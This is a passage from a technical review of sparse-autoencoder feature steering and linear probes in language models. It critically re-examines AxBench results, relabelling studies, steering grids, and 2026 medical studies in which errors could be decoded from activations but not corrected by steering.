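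Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Huang and colleagues, who tested explanations of individual neurons by intervention and found little causal effect even for explanations with high confidence scores.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures detection and steering separately for the same concepts. It uses two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts for each layer were sampled from Neuronpedia's labels, so every concept is the label of a particular SAE feature.

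For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that included it, and the Gemma model's ordinary responses were the negative examples. Methods that need labelled data used 144 examples per concept. The detection test used about 72 more, including some difficult negatives where a related word has a different meaning.

For steering, the model answered 10 general instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on five instructions and measured the result on the other five. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), addressed the instruction ($I$) and read as fluent text ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

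$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect and steer at the same time.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
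|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The smallest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most about one response in six passed all three criteria. Prompting did much better than every method that edits activations, and the mean difference did better than the SAE on both tasks.

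The two SAE rows are the clearest evidence that a feature can be better at detecting a concept without being better at steering towards it. Wu and colleagues first used the feature whose label was the concept, then instead picked the feature with the highest AUROC on the training examples. The second method raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. The probe also detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but its steering score was less than half that of the mean difference.

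The detection scores warrant caution for two reasons. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so the task seems to depend heavily on vocabulary. Also, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a method could partly learn to distinguish the two models' styles. GPT-4o mini also wrote the difficult negatives in the test set, which limits how much learning those styles could raise a method's score.

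The score of 0.695 measures how well these features detect the concepts in their own labels, so many of the labels must be poor descriptions even of what the features respond to. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this accounts for at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. A bad steering score could therefore mean either that the feature can't steer the model or that the researchers tested it for the wrong concept.

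### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute such failures to the choice of features. They score each feature separately for the inputs that activate it and for its effect on the output. Both scores start by applying the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction, which ranks tokens by how much the direction would promote them if it were added just before the output. They keep the top 20 tokens as a list $\ell$.

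The input score uses up to 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly. From each sentence they take the token with the highest activation. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the fraction that also appear in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A high input score means that the feature fires on the same words that its decoder direction resembles.

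The output score requires an intervention. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest activation of any SAE feature. They then raise the chosen feature by 10 times that value. Among the 20 tokens in $\ell$, they take the one that now ranks highest in the model's next-token predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

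$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

On a neutral prompt the second term is close to zero, so one steered run is enough. The rank also hardly matters, because Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary and even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability. The output score is in effect the probability of the highest-ranked listed token after very strong steering. The score suits features for words and narrow topics, but a feature that made the model more polite could spread its effect over hundreds of tokens and get a low score.

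Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of the two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

This pattern is partly due to the number of layers left after the edit. Near the end of the model, little computation remains, so adding a direction promotes the tokens it resembles almost automatically, as it did for the JSON format direction. When the edit is in an early layer, many later layers transform it before it affects the output. A feature with a low output score there doesn't promote the words its decoder direction resembles, but it could still have some other effect.

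Arad and colleagues give the example of a layer-8 feature that fires on "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When steered at medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with text about a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son. At high strength, it repeated "school" over and over. Arad and colleagues classify the medium strength as having no steering effect, but the feature seems to have made the model write what tends to follow "primary", as if it had just read that word.

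A contrasting example is a layer-22 feature for "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the best steering strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it only repeated "hair".

Features with high scores on both measures behaved more like the "primary" feature. They tended to make the model write words that often occur next to their top token. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

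To test whether output scores predict steering, Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from $\ell$ appeared in 20-token continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Using only the later layers raised the average to about 0.8, so much of the gain came from favouring those layers. The test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens. AxBench gives more independent evidence because a language model judges the text.

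### How much the filter improves steering on AxBench

Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, then removed features with low output scores. They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
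| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered scores are 2.9 and 3.4 times those Wu and colleagues reported, but only 1.9 and 1.2 times Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores. At layer 31, three-quarters of the total increase was present before Arad and colleagues removed any features.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Wu and colleagues took all their steering instructions from one general dataset, whereas Arad and colleagues also used GSM8K for mathematical concepts and another collection for ordinary text. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while the original benchmark used a GPT-4o model.

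They also combined the ratings differently, which probably matters. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's ratings, then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test responses, then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one response includes the concept but isn't fluent, with ratings of 2, 2 and 0 for concept, instruction and fluency. Another is fluent but leaves out the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both responses zero, so the average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never produce a lower score, so the new scores aren't comparable with the published ones, even for the same text.

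The filtered scores don't cover the same concepts either. Each concept in AxBench belongs to one feature, so removing the feature removes the concept. The filtered rows appear to average only the remaining concepts, and Arad and colleagues don't report how many that is. Suppose 100 of 500 features score 0.80 and the other 400 score 0.166, for an average of 0.293. Keeping only the 100 raises the average to 0.80 without improving steering for any concept.

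This also affects the comparison with other methods. Arad and colleagues report that filtered SAEs beat every other method of editing activations at layer 31 and reach 90.7% of the best one's score at layer 20. The 90.7% figure matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630, it would be 87%. The other methods' scores are averages over all 500 concepts, including those that the filter removed for the SAEs. A fair comparison would score every method on only the concepts that the filter kept.

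The filter is still useful for choosing among several candidate features for one concept. The output score takes about six seconds per feature to compute and helps identify which ones will produce the expected words. If the only candidate has a low score, the filter does not provide a way to steer that concept.

### Relabelling the features

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen challenged AxBench's conclusion by replacing the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics, and looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B that matched the tags. For each post, they computed the fraction of tokens on which a feature fired. They counted a feature as predicting a tag when this fraction exceeded a threshold chosen separately for each feature and tag.

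They scored each match with a modified F1 score. Let $TP$ be the number of tagged posts the feature finds, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of untagged posts it wrongly selects. If a fraction $\pi$ of posts has the tag, the score is

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN} \qquad\text{with}\qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. If a feature finds 60 of 100 tagged posts and wrongly selects 10 untagged posts, its ordinary F1 score is 0.71, but its modified score is 0.46. They then required an output score of at least 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches.

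With these labels, steering scores for several forums were about as high as AxBench's published result for LoRA, though still below prompting. The approach also worked at layer 17, which was not used to develop it. The gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly disappeared when only the ratings for including the concept were compared.

The comparison with LoRA has the same weakness as the one by Arad and colleagues. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, whereas the SAE scores come from the 50 best matches in each case. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because topics such as "baseball" are easier to write about than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain it. They call the work a partial rebuttal and describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, although the paper's full title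 says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each feature. Wu and colleagues also chose it separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen had more data for this choice, with 15 responses in each round of cross-validation instead of five, so their strengths may have been closer to the best ones.

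Removing the output score requirement reduced performance only modestly, so features chosen purely by correlation with the tags usually steered towards those topics. Even when they returned to the original Neuronpedia labels, the features their method had selected steered better than random ones. This surprised them, since correlation doesn't guarantee a causal effect.

How activity was measured may explain this result. To score well, a feature has to stay active through much of a post on its topic and rarely fire elsewhere. A feature that fires only on the word "primary" would score poorly, because it would be active on very few tokens in a post about schools. A high-scoring feature is more likely to represent what the text is about, and a model that represents the topic as baseball will tend to keep writing about baseball. If this is right, the gap between what a feature fires on and what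 it produces should be smaller for broad topics than for individual words. Nobody has tested this directly, and it wouldn't necessarily extend to behaviours such as refusal.

### What happens at other strengths

Checking a label at only one steering strength can also mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested features over a range of strengths, alone and in groups, and compared them with random directions. They call the full set of combinations a steering grid.

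One feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered with it while asking the model questions such as "Are you sentient?", with 96 responses at each strength:

| Steering strength | Responses with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
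| +1000 | 0% |

Amplifying the feature at +500 often led the model to replace disclaimers with musings about contemplation and the nature of thought. If the feature produced disclaimers, this should have kept their rate high. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the context in which the feature is normally active, not its effect at all steering strengths.

At +500, though, only 12 of the 96 responses were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for looping or very short text flagged none of the responses at this strength. The added steering vector was also about a third as long as a typical activation. Some of the fall in disclaimers could therefore reflect general damage.

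Gemma 2 2B provided a cleaner example. Subtracting a feature with a similar label, at a strength of 200, lowered the disclaimer rate from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of responses in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of the responses were intact. The disclaimer label correctly predicts the drop in disclaimers but not the change to "we", so this case is better evidence that the label is incomplete than that it is wrong.

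Such changes also seem uncommon, or at least hard to produce in readable text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other case in which the model switched coherently to another style. They attribute this to the text breaking down at the steering strengths needed to change the style.

Suppressing several features together also had an effect that could not be guessed from their labels. The researchers could suppress the disclaimer feature and two others, labelled as concerning philosophy of mind and wonder, one at a time at a strength of 500 without disrupting unrelated tasks. When they suppressed all three together, some recipes and instructions kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of content such as ingredients. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 responses, compared with none of 360 when the researchers suppressed other groups of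 three features and 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions that disturbed the activations equally.

Suppressing three features at 500 is a larger change than suppressing one at 500. When the researchers suppressed the philosophy feature alone at 1000, a change about as large as suppressing all three at 500, the codes appeared in 1 of 90 responses. That is well below the 7 of 72 for the three features together, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The controls make it likely that this group of features has a specific effect, though fewer than one in ten responses showed it.

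### Features that write a concept but never fire on it

The reverse also happens. The July 2026 audit *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found SAE features that matched a known true direction but never fired when the corresponding concept was present. Ablating such a feature does nothing because its value is already zero.

The audit used a toy network that compresses 32 concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. In a deliberately poor SAE, the features for 17 of those 22 concepts (77%) were inert. The abstract reports this as an inert rate of up to 77% among features that pass a standard test, a match with a cosine of at least 0.90, but the 22 include concepts that failed the test. In a more controlled rerun that counted only the features that passed, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one.

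In the good SAE, both inert matches had cosines above 0.999. They arose because the network had stored a pair of concepts in opposite directions. Suppose "apple" moves the activation to (1, 0) and "pear" moves it to (−1, 0). An SAE can cover both with one feature whose direction is (1, 0). The encoder sets negative values to zero, so the feature fires at 1 on "apple" and at 0 on "pear". A matching test that ignores sign still gives the feature a perfect score for both concepts.

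The feature is useless for detecting "pear", but it can still steer towards "pear". Subtracting (1, 0) from a neutral activation gives (−1, 0), the same activation as when "pear" is present. In the audit, ablating the features had no effect, but steering with them in this way had a large effect and moved the two intended concepts 310 and 203 times as much as the others on average.

It is still unclear how common this is in real models. The audit also covered 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using a lower cosine threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven features never fired on its concept. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The true directions in GPT-2 are also unknown, so the audit used estimates based on mean differences between prompts, and these estimates could be wrong.

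### Adding the neighbours of top-ranked features

Most methods for steering towards a task use many SAE features at once and choose those with the highest scores. Liu, Wang and Zou tested whether these are the best features to use in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). The tasks were writing with a chosen sentiment, avoiding toxic language, and handling conflicts between a passage and the model's memorised knowledge. They ranked features by four measures: difference in mean activation, difference in how often the feature fires, a combination of the two, and mutual information as in SPARE.

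Steering improved quickly as features were added, then levelled off or got worse. In another test, the top 50 features were kept and the next 50 were replaced with a random choice from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 attempts, some of these sets steered Gemma 2 2B better than the original top 100. This evidence is weakened by the number of attempts, because some of the 32 sets would probably do better by chance even if all the sets were equally good.

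Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. Some of these features may not rank highly even if they would steer as well as those that do. To address this, Liu and colleagues take the top-ranked features in order and add each one's nearest neighbours, measured by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They choose the neighbours from a larger pool of fairly high-ranked features and keep the total number of features the same. They give less similar neighbours a smaller steering strength.

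On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, this raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking rule. The gains were usually small, averaging 1.4 percentage points and ranging from 0.02 to 4.5, and 17 of the 24 passed a lenient significance test. On Gemma 3 12B, success rose in 11 of 12 comparisons.

In a further test, on the toxicity task, sets that combined the top features with their nearest neighbours did 2.0 to 6.1 points better than sets that combined the same top features with random ones from the pool. Unless the steering strength is retuned for each set, some of this gain could come from stronger steering, because similar directions add up to a longer vector. Two vectors of length one have a sum of length 1.41 if they are perpendicular, but 1.73 if their cosine is 0.5.

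The labels give only mixed support for feature splitting as the explanation. A feature for strong frustration or anger had neighbours for profanity and negative emotion, as expected, but their cosine similarities to it were only about 0.2. The closest pair among the published examples, at 0.54, was a feature for differing values in relationships and one for women's health issues in the workplace. Another neighbour of the same feature, at 0.44, was labelled as a feature for programming errors. Either these neighbours are not parts of one concept, or the labels don't describe what the features share.

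Before Liu and colleagues added any neighbours, SAE steering beat the ordinary mean difference in 20 of the 24 comparisons, whereas AxBench ranked SAEs below the mean difference. The results probably differ because AxBench steered with one feature at a time, while these methods combined at least 100. A weighted sum of many features can approximate the mean difference while leaving out some of its irrelevant parts, so it doesn't depend on any single feature producing the concept it detects.

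## When errors can be read from activations but not corrected

When researchers steer a model towards a topic or a refusal, they know roughly what the output should look like. Correcting errors is harder because the right answer differs from one question to the next. If a probe can tell from the activations that a model is going wrong, researchers can try pushing them towards those of correct responses. Two medical studies from 2026 describe such attempts, most of which failed.

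### What "overthinking" means

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines wrong answers to questions that a model usually gets right. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each, reasoning step by step. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to the same question were correct. More than 99% of wrong answers were that long, so the label in effect marks occasional failures on questions within the model's ability. It covers 31% of the wrong answers.

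Liu trained a linear probe on the last token of each finished response to separate overthinking from other kinds of wrong answer. It classified 71.6% of the examples correctly. A third of the examples were overthinking, so always guessing "not overthinking" would score 66.7%. The probe found 34% of the overthinking cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 62.3%. The detailed results show that 71.6% is the ordinary accuracy, although the abstract calls it the balanced accuracy.

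A probe on the last prompt token had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%. Liu compares this with 71.6% and concludes that the signal arises while the model writes, rather than from the difficulty of the question. The comparable balanced accuracy is 62.3%, which reduces the gap from 17 points to 8 and makes the conclusion plausible but less secure.

Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers to the same questions. It scored 81.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it gave Liu a much stronger signal to steer with.

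### Twenty-nine ways to steer

Liu tested 29 steering configurations on the 1,273 questions of the test set, where the unsteered model scored about 65%. The directions included mean differences between correct and wrong answers, probe weights, and mean differences from the last prompt token. Some configurations steered several layers at once or combined up to five directions. At the most common strength, 1.5, steering moved the activation by about 17% of its length. These six configurations show the range of results:

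| Direction | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Correct answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for the detected kind of error | −0.2 | 32.0 | 17.4 |
| Same, across five layers | −1.6 | 35.5 | 22.2 |
| Same, from the last prompt token | +1.6 | 34.7 | 16.4 |
| Probe for overthinking against correct answers | +1.5 | 36.0 | 15.8 |
| Same probe, twice the strength | −3.8 | 33.7 | 22.4 |
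| Direction shared by all kinds of error | −12.1 | 28.2 | 33.7 |

None of the 29 configurations significantly improved accuracy, and the largest gain was 1.8 points. Seven configurations significantly lowered accuracy when tested individually, although the abstract describes all the effects as roughly zero.

The tests can't rule out a modest gain from a single configuration. The 95% confidence interval for the configuration with the largest gain runs from −0.8 to +4.4 points. Liu calculates that if the true effect were at least 2.5 points, the chance of seeing all 29 configurations near zero would be below $10^{-15}$. This is evidence against a gain common to all of them, but one could still have had an effect of that size.

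A larger improvement was possible, since taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%. This method corrects every overthinking error by definition, because an error counts as overthinking only when most of the samples for that question are right.

The main steering test was not ideal for finding such a gain, though. Liu collected the training answers with a lot of randomness in word choice but steered with very little. With so little randomness, the model gets most of the overthinking questions right, so the test contained relatively few of the errors that steering was supposed to fix. In a follow-up on 300 questions with the original randomness, steering lowered the accuracy of individual answers by 7.9 points, so a shortage of suitable errors doesn't explain the failure.

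### Checking the code and ablating the direction

A bug could also produce a null result, so Liu used the same code to steer refusals. The direction came from 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, and the test used 50 borderline ones. The model refused four of these without steering and up to nine with it. Steering towards refusal produced more refusals than steering away from it on seven prompts, and fewer on none. If the direction had no effect, the chance of all seven differences going this way would be $0.5^7 \approx 0.008$.

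The check shows that the code could change behaviour in the intended direction. But it used later layers and larger strengths than most of the medical experiments, so it doesn't show that the medical settings were strong enough. The medical answers are better evidence that they were. When Liu reran three conditions and kept the full text, 38% to 56% of the answers had changed, with a shift towards one answer letter. Steering affected the model but didn't make it more accurate.

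Liu also ablated the overthinking direction at layer 16, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with 131 answers corrected and 177 spoiled. If the direction represented only a tendency to make errors, removing it should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged. On a subset of 300 questions, ablating the direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Ablating each of ten random directions instead raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and the most harmful one lowered it by 2.0.

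According to a footnote, the experiment behind this result used an ordinary projection along the mean difference, although the method named in the abstract is LEACE, a more elaborate way to remove a concept. The projection sets the component along the direction to zero rather than to its average, so it may have put the model in an unusual state. Removing a random direction would rarely do this. A variant that adjusts for variation within each group lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not significant. The harm seems specific to the direction, but it may not come from losing information about errors.

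### Missed hazards in clinical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied a more dangerous kind of error, in which a model fails to detect that a patient needs urgent help. It used 400 short cases, and physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest are real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme. The model responded in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the response contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

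A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. The two figures measure different things, since AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, while the 45.1% depends on the model's threshold for calling a case hazardous. The probe's accuracy was 96% and the model's was 70%, a gap of 26 points.

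The probe could also have had help from the way the cases were put together. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases are real messages. A detector that only recognised who wrote the text would have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{132}{144}-\frac{68}{256}\right)\approx 0.83$$

This doesn't account for the whole result. Even if the probe perfectly separated all cases from different sources, an overall AUROC of 0.982 would require an AUROC of about 0.92 or more among the physician's cases. Among the real messages, which contain only 12 hazards, the AUROC could be as low as 0.70. The probe therefore detects hazards in the physician's cases, but its performance on real messages is uncertain.

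The phrase list undercounted the hazards the model detected. Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't count. A more permissive list raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 105, so about half of the 79 "missed" hazards may not have been missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their comparisons because they scored steered and unsteered responses in the same way. But they computed their steering directions from the difference between detected and missed hazards, so the directions could partly represent word choice, and some of the corrections could be changes in wording.

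### Four methods, two of them nearly identical

Basu and colleagues compared four ways to correct the missed hazards. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 labelled concepts that a user can set by hand. The other three changed Qwen's activations by clamping SAE features or by adding a mean difference at layer 22 or layer 23:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
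|---|---|---|
| Steerling, 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The paper concludes that only steering at layer 23 produced a net gain, correcting 24% of the missed hazards and gaining 15 cases overall. But its results also show a net gain of 11 at layer 22. The paper gives the two methods different names, but they use the same formula at neighbouring layers, and at strength 5 their net gains were almost equal (11 and 10). It makes more sense to count them as one method that partly worked.

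Steering with the random direction lost six cases at strength 5, so the gains at that strength probably don't come from general disturbance, but there was no random control at strength 10. The benefit of steering is also hard to judge because Basu and colleagues tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they used to compute it. They report no steered results for the harmless cases, so steering may simply have made the model recommend urgent care more often.

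Clamping the SAE features changed no outputs, even when the features were random. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But their procedure passed the activation through the SAE's decoder, and the reconstruction errors alone would normally change some responses. They didn't report a check like the refusal test, so the intervention may not have reached the model.

### The same gap in other tasks

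*Representation Without Control* examines risk-taking after gains and losses in Gemma 3 4B. People take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still open, like a fall in the price of shares they hold, or settled, like a loss on shares they have sold. The model's activations scored higher along one direction for the settled version of a scenario than for the open version in 91.1% of 756 held-out pairs. Steering along this direction on 648 prompts did not change the median wager or the median risk rating at any strength.

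Steering hardly changed how the model classified the scenario either. When the model was asked directly whether the outcome was settled, steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. The experiment steered at one token position in one layer, which may have been too little to alter the concept, let alone a decision based on it.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether a model would answer synthetic logic questions correctly. The model runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, although the model hadn't yet stated an answer. Question difficulty explains part of this. But in 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe ranked the correct answer higher 74% of the time.

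Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction:

- the probe's weights;
- a rescaled version of those weights;
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers;
- the gradient of a probe's score;
- three small trained networks, one derived from a classifier, one trained to favour the correct answer and one trained on a reward for success.

None of the interventions consistently improved the answers. The network trained on a reward did better during training, but on 12 held-out tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. All the tests were small, and the directions came from older probes, so the best probe, with an AUROC of 0.758, has not yet been tested for steering.

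### Does the error share a direction with the task?

Liu favours the explanation that the overthinking signal shares its direction with computation the model needs to answer correctly. Pushing along the direction would then disturb that computation, and ablating it would remove something useful. The main measure of this overlap is a "specificity ratio". If $v_m$ is the direction from wrong answers of kind $m$ to correct answers, and $\bar v$ is the average of these directions over the three kinds of error, the ratio is

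$$\text{specificity}_m=\frac{\lVert v_m-\text{proj}_{\bar v}\,v_m\rVert^2}{\lVert v_m\rVert^2}$$

The ratio, which averaged 0.119, measures only how similar the three error directions are to one another. For three unit vectors with the same cosine $c$ between each pair, it equals $2(1-c)/3$, and the average cosine of 0.82 gives 0.12. Liu takes the ratio to mean that 88% of the signal overlaps with the task's computation. But all three directions lead from wrong answers to correct ones, so they would probably be similar whether or not the model used them to reason.

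The refusal direction scored 0.999 for specificity, which Liu suggests may help explain why refusal can be steered. But almost any direction unrelated to medical errors would score about as high. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would average around 0.9998, and random directions rarely steer anything.

Ablating the overthinking direction caused harm, and steering along the shared direction caused a 12.1-point loss. These results are better evidence for an overlap, but as Liu acknowledges, they fit equally well with the direction being part of correct reasoning itself. In either case, a researcher can't change the direction without side effects on the answer.

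### Can one fixed push repair many steps of reasoning?

Even without any overlap, errors may differ too much for one vector to fix. For example, one error may be a confusion between two drugs and another a misread test result. Liu shifted the overthinking activations by the difference between the overthinking and correct groups' averages, and only 58% of them ended up closer to the correct group.

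A small neural network that computed a different push for each activation did better than a fixed push, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 right answers wrong. This supports the idea that using a fixed push is part of the problem, but the evidence is weak because accuracy in unsteered runs ranged from 64.0% to 67.4%. The network also halved the distance between the average overthinking activation and the average correct one, which suggests that moving activations closer to the correct average improves accuracy only a little.

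Correction may also fail because the signal comes too late. A probe on a finished response can detect a mistake that is already in the text, but changing the activations then doesn't rewrite the earlier steps. Kirin found that a language model fine-tuned to read only the visible text predicted correctness about as well as the activation probe. Much of the signal was therefore available in the text. The failure of fixed steering on GSM8K is also consistent with the signal coming too late.

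Long reasoning can't explain every steering failure, though. In *Representation Without Control*, steering had no reliable effect even though the model only had to give two numbers.

### Do later layers counteract the push?

A model might also correct for the intervention before it affects the output. Liu cites a 2026 study of "endogenous resistance" to steering, in which McKenzie and colleagues identified circuits in language models that counteract steering. The SAE result in the triage study would fit this explanation if the intervention worked properly, but it is doubtful that it did.

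In the overthinking study, resistance doesn't seem to be the main problem. If later layers had cancelled the intervention's effect, most answers should have stayed the same, but around half changed in the three conditions that Liu reran. Partial resistance could still remove the useful part of an intervention and leave the harmful part, but none of these experiments tested for that.

### Is the label a property of a single answer?

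The overthinking label depends on the model's other attempts at the same question as well as on the response itself. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each of ten attempts. A wrong answer counts as overthinking only if at least six of the other nine attempts are correct, which happens 48% of the time. The same response could therefore get either label, depending on how the other attempts turned out. A direction computed from such labels may correspond to questions of medium difficulty rather than to anything that went wrong in a particular answer.

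This is a good reason to doubt the steering directions based on the difference between overthinking and other errors. It applies less to the probe that compared overthinking with correct answers to the same questions, because that probe had to separate right responses from wrong ones. Steering with that probe raised accuracy by 1.5 points at normal strength, which wasn't significant, and lowered it by 3.8 points at twice the strength.

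Like Galeone and colleagues' probe for invented entities, the triage study's probe with an AUROC of 0.982 detects a fact about the prompt rather than an error by the model.

### Is the signal simply too weak?

The overthinking probe was less than 5 points better than always guessing the more common label, so its weakness is an obvious explanation. The triage and risk-taking studies seem to count against this, because their signals were strong and steering still mostly failed. But those signals described the prompt. For a fairer comparison, one should look at how well the activations reveal the error itself:

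| Study | What the detector separated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | overthinking from other errors | 62.3% balanced accuracy |
| Liu | overthinking from correct answers | 81.5% accuracy |
| Basu and colleagues | detected from missed hazards | 0.814 AUROC |
| Kirin | future correct from incorrect answers | 0.758 AUROC |

The figure for missed hazards is probably too high, since the direction came from the same cases. None of these studies found a near-perfect signal for errors and then failed to correct them. A moderate signal and errors that need different corrections would explain the results at least as well as any special barrier between detection and control.

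### Using the signal to abstain

A probe can be useful without steering if the system withholds answers that the probe flags as unreliable. Liu trained a probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out training answers and 0.610 on the test set. The best of five simple uncertainty measures reached 0.569. Prompting the model to state its confidence worked about as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.635, but the prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

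If the system answered only the 60% of test questions with the highest probe scores, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. The unfiltered accuracy was therefore 66.8%, and the share of correct answers among those it withheld was

$$\frac{66.8-0.6\times 72.3}{0.4}\approx 59\%$$

This is a large loss, since more than half of the withheld answers were right. Majority voting over ten samples achieved 72.7% without withholding any answers, but it takes ten times as much computation. The probe makes most sense when a system has enough computation for only one response and can pass doubtful cases to a person.

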